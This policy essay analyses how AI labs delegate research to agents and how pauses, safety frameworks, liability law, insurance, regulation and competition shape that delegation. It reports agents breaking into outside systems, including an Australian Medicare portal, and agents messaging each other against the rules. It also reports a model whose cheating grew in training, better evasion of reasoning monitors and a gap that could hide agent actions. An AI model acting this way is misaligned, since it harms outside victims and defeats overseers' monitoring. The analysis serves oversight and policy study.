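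Anthropic had similar incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. The January attack that came to light in September was the fourth case. Anthropic halted its external security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later resumed the evaluations with a classifier that can block an action as it happens. For August, when at least some of these restrictions probably applied, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and that about 30,000 agents were at work. The restrictions may have lowered these figures, but they did not stop Anthropic from delegating research on a large scale.

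### Where the freed chips went

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, the model it would release in September, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments. Many jobs did not yet meet the new standard, so they stayed paused while engineers adapted them, starting with safety and alignment work.

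OpenAI published what happened to its chips in the following week. The figures cover reinforcement learning and count the chips allocated to each class of model. Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their allocation and all other models gained 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes. If A is Astra's allocation before the restriction and O is everyone else's, then

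0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's explanation is that computing power is flexible and researchers will find another use for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* likewise suggests that restricting one model may shift computing power to other research without slowing AI development overall.

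The data support this reading but don't prove it. Other projects were still recovering from the July shutdown, so their allocation might have risen in August anyway. Astra's allocation had already fallen before 7 August, and most of what remained was for testing safety and security improvements, so the 59.2% does not measure a cut from normal levels. An hour of chip time is also more useful on some projects than on others. Researchers had presumably put work on Astra because they expected to learn most there. If so, the replacement experiments were worth less than 85% of what OpenAI lost.

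How much less depends on the gap between the best model and the next best, which can be small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a demanding coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A team that lost access to Astra would lose little by using Sol for that kind of work.

The July shutdown had a different effect because it removed an environment that many projects shared. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Unlike a rule about one model, a rule about the environment in which all models run leaves researchers with few alternatives until they meet its conditions.

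Moving work to weaker models gave a model exceptionally good at hacking fewer chances to attack OpenAI's network, even with every chip still in use, but did very little to slow the approach of fully automated research. Whether the restriction worked therefore depends on its purpose. Companies can adopt such restrictions more easily because withdrawing one model doesn't require giving up much research. Managers' willingness to do so is therefore poor evidence that they would stop delegating research to AI altogether.

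### The September pause and the next release

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* points out that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months and came amid reports of agents going beyond their tasks on American government websites.

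OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to use or that its monitors would detect.

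On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. METR and Redwood Research had published the results of their short summer visit the day before the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the weaknesses they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI ended the pause based on its own judgment rather than that of METR and Redwood.

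OpenAI's researchers kept increasing their use of agents during this period. The median researcher's daily use in September was about two and a half times the mid-August level, even though the pause covered the last third of the month. Use rose again in October, though some of that increase may have been a rebound from the pause. Researchers could also have turned to less capable models while the strongest were unavailable, as they seem to have done in August.

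During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice over the kind of fault that matters most in an autonomous researcher. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally.

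OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about seven weeks later. It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. Mowshowitz doubts that such monitoring will stay very useful where it matters, but he accepts that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

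Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already warned in September that the company could rely less and less on reading a model's reasoning, partly because advanced models can manipulate it and partly because they can complete some complex tasks without writing any (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress. In an early test of that prediction, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with extra safeguards, even though reading its reasoning had become less dependable by one measure. So far, the constraint seems to affect what safeguards a company must build more than whether it goes ahead.

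### What the safety frameworks require

A safety framework is supposed to settle these questions before an incident occurs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds for automated AI research, simplified below. The Google DeepMind entries describe the 2025 version of its framework.

| Developer | Threshold | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
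| OpenAI, Critical | AI fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a review of the safety argument |
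| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection still |
| Anthropic, early warning | The company's overall progress about doubles | A risk report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made self-improvement one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The company tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It put "long-range autonomy" in a separate research group because its dangers did not yet meet all five criteria. The framework therefore sets thresholds for how well a model can do AI research, but not for how long a model works alone.

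GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. In the five tests behind the rating, a model has to find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, speed up a calculation on an OpenAI chip, train a small language model faster, improve an already trained model, and build a predictor from competition data. Each test has a checkable answer, and none requires the model to choose a research question or abandon a failing project, so an agent could reach High with little research judgment. The poll of 28 researchers is a more direct measure, because it compared OpenAI's newest internal model with an assistant almost identical to the one that defines High, and 27 of them preferred the model to the assistant.

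Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards but not to delegate less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that before OpenAI extended the model's use inside the company, it assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that watches models' tasks and can stop them. The High level doesn't limit the number of agents or reserve any research decision for people.

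Much of the delegated work may not involve a High model. GPT-6.2 Sol falls below the threshold, and OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol by default, including for technical tasks. A company could run tens of thousands of copies of such a model without crossing the threshold, because the threshold depends on the model's capabilities rather than on what the company lets it do, which is the subject of the delegation premise.

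The Critical level is stricter because OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches it, whether or not the company plans to release the model. No model has reached Critical for self-improvement, but Astra reached it for cybersecurity, which gives some idea of what might happen. OpenAI restricted the model on 7 August and began releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks later. In between, according to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its own work on Astra and added protections against harmful hacking. If OpenAI responded to fully automated research the same way, it would treat Critical as a demanding engineering standard to meet as fast as it could.

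The July incident exposed a weakness in rules that apply mainly before release. An internal model that nobody planned to release was mainly responsible, and its tendency to cheat had grown during training. OpenAI now requires more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and plans to revise its framework to cover training and release together. It held back its largest run partly to gather this evidence from smaller runs first. This amounts to asking for a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Google DeepMind's framework already extends safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

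A safety case suits delegated research better than a release test does, because it can cover the period in which agents do the work. But the company writes the case and usually judges it, and the evidence may come from agents. OpenAI recognises this problem in the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how a model could alter test results, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such actions might look like ordinary work and, if nobody caught them, could compromise the safety measures for later models.

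METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research is the closest to an outside judgment of this kind. METR could call the risk low and still think that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, because there is still a gap between a company that works faster and one that needs no researchers. METR's later study of Anthropic's pace also found this gap.

That gap is a good reason to think Anthropic's agents were not about to take over its research in 2026. It is less useful as a trigger for stopping, because agents could close it one kind of task at a time. If a company cannot tell within a factor of two how much its agents speed it up, it may pass a threshold without knowing. Its managers will then have to interpret doubtful evidence just when delegating more looks most attractive.

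### Delegation on new terms

The pauses disrupted OpenAI's work enough to count as real caution. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for about 25 of the 121 days between the July shutdown and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It also delayed its largest run and gave up a planned product. Research effort shifted toward safety and alignment, which gained more documented working time between January and September than any other research area, and the growth sped up after July. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, would probably have rejected a proposal to do all this.

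But the number of agents at work did not fall for long, if at all. They lost internet access and some of their standing privileges on the company's systems. Their authority over research hardly changed, because people made the main decisions both before and after the incidents. Supervision became tighter, mostly through more automation. On this evidence, the company responded with caution by changing the conditions of delegation, not by reversing it.

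The repairs also created new work for agents. OpenAI used agents to test its defences in September, and it expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. This is reasonable, because agents can search for flaws faster than people can. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its network for the same reason.

It is harder to judge how the companies would respond to less obvious misconduct. In late May, about eight weeks before the shutdown, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests went on. OpenAI stopped its frontier training only when it could connect the activity to a break-in at another company. If an agent falsified research results, its managers would see only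 a series of experiments that had come out slightly wrong, with no comparable event to prompt a response.

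## Liability, insurance, regulation and reputation

People outside a company can make its managers take notice of an agent's misconduct. A research lead who lets agents work unchecked saves time and loses nothing personally if one of them damages a stranger's computers. But the company may face a lawsuit, a fine, higher insurance premiums or lost customers, which gives its lawyers and finance staff a reason to restrict what the lead may do. This pressure arises only if an outsider suffers harm, notices it and traces it to the company, so it does little to prevent falsified experiments.

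### Who answers for an agent

Suppose a research agent searching the internet for data breaks into a hospital's server to get it and knocks the booking system offline for two days. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it would have to rely on tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as carelessness.

To win a claim for negligence, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution even though

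B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running agents, B would be $200 million. If the monitoring lowered the yearly chance of a serious break-in by five percentage points, going without it would be negligent once a break-in cost more than $4 billion. Cutting off internet access for agents that don't need it is much cheaper, so it would pass the test at far smaller losses.

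Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the forecast, although few owners supplied radios at the time. Past incidents also affect liability. Since July 2026, no developer can plausibly claim that it could not foresee an agent leaving its test environment. A court would probably not expect people to approve every command, but it might well ask why the agent had access it did not need, who responded to the alarms and how soon the company warned the hospital.

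Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and stay very risky even when everyone takes care. Courts rarely add new activities to this category. Strict liability for defective products also fits poorly, because it covers things a company sells or supplies, and an internal research agent is not sold or supplied to anyone.

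Employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, however well they supervised them. If this rule covered AI agents, the developer would owe the hospital compensation no matter how well it had monitored the agent. But an agent is not a legal person and cannot be an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The developer could still be liable for an engineer who carelessly gave the agent its access, but that claim would again depend on negligence.

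A company can't avoid liability by blaming the software, though. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the bad advice it gave. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

The liability rule affects how many agents a company runs. Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that supervises its agents to the required standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no legal reason to run fewer agents. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so each extra agent adds to the damages it can expect to pay.

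### What a company would actually pay

A company that cares only about its profits will delegate if

G > p × D + R

G is the expected gain from delegating, p is the probability that the agents cause serious harm, D is the damages the company would actually pay, and R is the expected loss from a worse reputation. D can be much smaller than the harm itself:

D = q × min(H, W)

Here H is the harm, W is the most the company can pay, and q is the chance that the victims discover what happened, identify the company and win.

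Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to gain $10 billion from a year of loosely supervised research, with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the company can lose no more than the $500 billion it has, so its expected damages are only $5 billion even if victims always win in court. Adding $1 billion for harm to its reputation brings the total to $6 billion, which is less than the gain, so the company delegates. If victims win only half the time, the total falls to $3.5 billion.

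Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. It also distorts which precautions the company buys.

| Precaution | Reduction in expected harm | Saving for the company, if victims always win |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Limits the damage to $1 trillion | $40 billion | Nothing |

The second precaution is better for everyone else, but the company would go bankrupt either way. A bankrupt company has already lost its customers, so R adds little in the worst cases. Managers may care about more than profit, though, and founders rarely want their company destroyed.

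Liability works much better for harms a company can afford. If q is close to 1, a 5% chance of $20 billion in damage costs this company an expected $1 billion, the same as it costs the victims. Ordinary hacking by research agents mostly causes harms of this kind. The takeovers in *AI 2027* and Cotra's essay would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, and victims might have no court in which to sue.

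### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to get around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, if the same conduct also risked a disaster for which nobody could collect damages. He would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance.

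The award in each payable case would be

punitive damages = expected harm from uncollectable disasters / expected number of payable cases

Suppose a year of delegated research brings a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $5 billion. To make the company bear all of it, a court would have to add $50 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened. Weil would make awards larger for accidents that more closely resemble the feared disaster, so a company would save the most money by fixing the faults most likely to cause that disaster.

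That award is 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the constitution. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, less than 2% of the amount the formula requires. Most American states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them even when a company's conduct was neither.

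Judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance of disaster were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $5 billion. The method also depends on small accidents happening first. A patient, deceptive agent might cause none before a disaster, and a company that expected none would set no money aside for damages. A legislature could avoid waiting for an accident by charging the $5 billion as an annual fee, but officials would still have to estimate the chance of disaster.

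Large awards could also make companies less willing to look for accidents. This is a serious drawback when only the developer's own records show what its agents did, as happened in Australia.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

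OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of agent runs. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

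The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

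Kwon's admission means that q would have been close to zero if OpenAI had kept quiet. D was also small, because the files were not sensitive and the agency's main loss was the time its staff spent on repairs. OpenAI therefore had little financial reason to prevent this breach and some financial reason to hide it. It still reported the breach, though late, and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

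The inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), but no charges had followed by November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Computer crimes generally require a person who intended the unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI intended it.

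On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, when harm results. Prosecutors would not have to identify a person who intended the harm, but they would have to argue about whether supervision was reasonable, much as in a negligence case. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and standards that cover a model's development as well as its release. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, and the government has not said how large the penalties will be.

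HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that companies that notify victims promptly will probably get some protection from penalties. That would partly address the worry about hidden accidents, because a company that finds a breach in its own records would have a reason to report it.

OpenAI reported a later hack much faster. Kwon told the hearing that real-time monitoring had let the company warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

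### Investigations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

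Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that end in real hacks, which sounds closer to strict liability than to negligence.

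The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An unfair practice has to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, which is hard to show when an agent breaks into a government server and takes no personal data. Deception may be easier to prove. If a company told its customers that people closely supervise its agents, and its internal records showed otherwise, the false statement could be a violation even if no agent had done any damage. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and seek penalties for each breach. The order could require outside assessments of how the company supervises its agents.

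Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). An inquiry can bring out internal documents that would help private plaintiffs prove what the company knew and when, although a senator cannot award damages or impose a fine.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. That case is about the safety of young ChatGPT users, not research agents.

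### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can make a developer pay every year for a remote risk. An insurer may also refuse cover, or charge more, unless the developer restricts what its agents can access, so the developer might have to improve its supervision before any accident happens. This works only if insurers are willing to cover the risk.

Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies (*Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*). Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative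 AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

Insurers can absorb one large loss more easily than thousands of losses at once. If a fault in one model made agents at 10,000 companies delete their customers' records on the same day, an insurer could not rely on premiums from unaffected clients to pay the claims. Thousands of copies of a model inside one developer create the same problem on a smaller scale, because they share its faults.

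Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than the companies that develop it. Developers face a more direct shortage of cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic*, that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. $300 million would pay for 0.006% of the disaster in the earlier example.

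A developer without insurance has to pay for its own accidents, which should make it more careful about accidents whose damages it can afford. But it also has no insurer with money at stake and a right to ask questions. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would provide such an insurer, but the insurer's stake would be limited to the amount it was willing to cover.

### Laws on internal use

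Legislators wrote most AI rules for products that reach the public. A few recent ones also apply to models that a company uses internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and regularly send a summary of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

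The law lets the company decide what its framework contains. A developer could publish a framework under which 30,000 agents do most of its research with only automated monitoring, and it would comply as long as it followed that framework. If the developer promised human review and then dropped that review, the state could seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day to have models search its records for past incidents, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that spending.

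SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

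New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on internal use. The New York act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines and a narrower reach. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Its recitals also exclude models that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A lawyer might argue that agents which do most of the research behind a commercial model are essential to it, but the developer would reply that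 the Act exempts that research.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes somewhat further. Signatories commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life and to writing a report on each model that describes how it is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But these commitments apply to models that a company places on the European market. A model that its developer never releases, like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, could do a lot of delegated work without a report of its own.

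None of these laws caps the number of agents or requires a person to make any research decision. They could still make delegating research to agents riskier for a company, because a court could compare the company's written account of how it uses AI internally with what it did.

### Reputation and revenue

The developers have not visibly lost customers because of bad publicity. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's revenue was close to $70 billion a year in late September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026), compared with reports of over $40 billion in mid-August. Between those reports, OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack and disclosed six more incidents.

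The incidents may still have done damage. The two figures may count revenue differently. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and demand for a much better model could have hidden a loss of trust. The Medicare breach became public only days before the later figure, so most business customers would not have had time to change supplier.

Customers may react weakly, though, because the victims were outsiders and businesses that buy coding help may care mainly about what the product does to their own systems. They would probably react more strongly if an agent stole or destroyed their data.

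Governments may matter more to R than customers do. In an August survey of Australians, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The Medicare breach had not yet been disclosed, so it cannot explain this result. But that concern about AI helps explain why the breach led to plans for a new regulator, even though Albanese called its direct effects minor. Albanese has said that AI companies will lack community support unless they earn a "social licence".

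In response, OpenAI has dedicated about 7,000 chips to searching for past incidents, which costs over $180 million a year at the current rate, or about 0.3% of the reported revenue. Kwon also told the Australian hearing that the share of the company's computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". This spending far exceeds any fine under the American state laws, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from fear of regulators and how much from the company's own worry about its models.

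## Competition and other pressures to delegate

Lawsuits and regulators give a developer reasons to restrict its agents, while its rivals give it reasons not to. People who expect companies to hand over their research quickly usually argue along these lines:

- A company that delegates more of its research, with fewer checks, improves its models faster.
- Even a small lead is valuable.
- Rivals will delegate whatever the company does.
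- A company that holds back therefore falls behind, and the world is no safer for it.

Even a manager who worries a great deal about AI takeover could accept all four claims and conclude that caution would achieve nothing, so the argument doesn't depend on managers being reckless. Cotra assumed a race of this kind in her scenario, but the claims can be tested separately.

### A two-team race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

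score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In delegated research, a lower s might mean that agents run experiments nobody has reviewed.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

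For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and know each other's strength, with e at 0.5. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins by 0.5 to 0.4. But the weaker team can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.9, which raises its expected value to about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it lets its rival win safely. The stronger team then lowers its own safety to retake the lead, and the two keep cutting safety in response to each other.

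They stop when winning is no longer worth the extra risk to the weaker team. If the stronger team's safety is s and its lead is Δ, the weaker team has to go below s − Δ to win, and it gets s(1 − e) if it loses. It will undercut as long as

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The stronger team therefore settles at a safety level of Δ/e, or at complete safety if its lead is larger than e. In the example, that level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Compared with complete safety by both teams, the stronger team's expected value falls from 1 to 0.2 and the weaker team's from 0.5 to 0.1.

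| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster at e = 0.25 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2 and e is 0.5, two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster is 19%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 23%. With five fully informed teams, it is 45%. Companies that publish how fast their research is going may therefore encourage their rivals to hurry. Knowledge of a rival's precautions could help, however, because teams that can check each other's safety can hold each other to an agreement.

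Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI companies. The model has a single winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and a company in second place still has customers. Losing one round therefore hurts a real company less, which weakens its reason to cut safety. But a company that isn't in the lead can also cause a disaster. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how risky their choices are. Real managers disagree enormously about the risk, and one who thinks it is negligible may drop precautions even without a rival. Finally, precautions don't always slow a company down. OpenAI lost weeks of training after its July break-in, and better isolation beforehand would have taken less time.

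The model also doesn't let teams commit in advance, which matters a lot for the claim that caution achieves nothing. If the stronger team in the example could credibly promise to stay at complete safety, the weaker team would win at a safety level of just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be about 10% instead of 80%. The stronger team would also prefer this, since its expected payoff would be 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) instead of 0.2. So a cautious leader can make the world much safer by losing, at least if it doesn't hate its rival too much. But the promise would be hard to keep, because once the weaker team had chosen 0.9, the leader could win with a safety level of 0.99.

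### What a company gains by loosening supervision

Delegation seems to speed up research, as METR's review of Anthropic suggested, but people still directed that research. Competition could therefore explain why a company runs 30,000 agents, but not why it would supervise them loosely, unless looser supervision brought a further gain.

Automated monitoring slows research too little to matter much in a race. Suppose agents use 10% of a company's research compute and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running them, as it does at OpenAI. Experiments then get 88% of the compute instead of 90%. In Greenblatt's function, progress is proportional to compute to the power of 0.45, so research slows by about 1%, or four days a year.

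Human review can slow a project far more than monitoring does. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, a company with fast agents could make a project about 50% faster by no longer having people check the work. Agents still choose experiments worse than researchers do, so a company that removed people from those choices would probably slow itself down. Competition therefore pushes companies most strongly to cut the time people spend reading agents' work. Companies have much less to gain by switching off their monitors and, for now, little reason to let agents set the research agenda.

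### How close the rivals are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI found that 17 models then took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The lead passed between companies less often than this suggests. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and the new leading model often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI led for more than five months with o3-pro, GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro, from June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November. By the same scores, OpenAI also led for nearly all of the time from December 2025 to June 2026, though sometimes only just. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 0.3 points below OpenAI's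 best model, and both scores were uncertain by several points.

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger when the leaders are this close. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost the lead without going out of business, so a lead of a few weeks can't have been decisive so far. The index mostly covers released models, whereas companies do their research with internal ones, so a company could be well ahead without its rivals knowing for sure.

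A short lead would be worth much more if it grew by itself. If delegation doubles a company's pace and its rival follows two months later, the first company is ahead by two months of ordinary progress, which the rival can cover in one month at the doubled pace. The gap stays at one month unless the leader's pace keeps rising. By the rough calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback from better AI to faster research was a little more than half as strong as it would need to be to keep the pace rising. So a cautious company would probably have lost only weeks, and could have caught up later. But its managers can't be sure this will still be true next year, and fear of missing the change could push them to delegate before the evidence justifies it.

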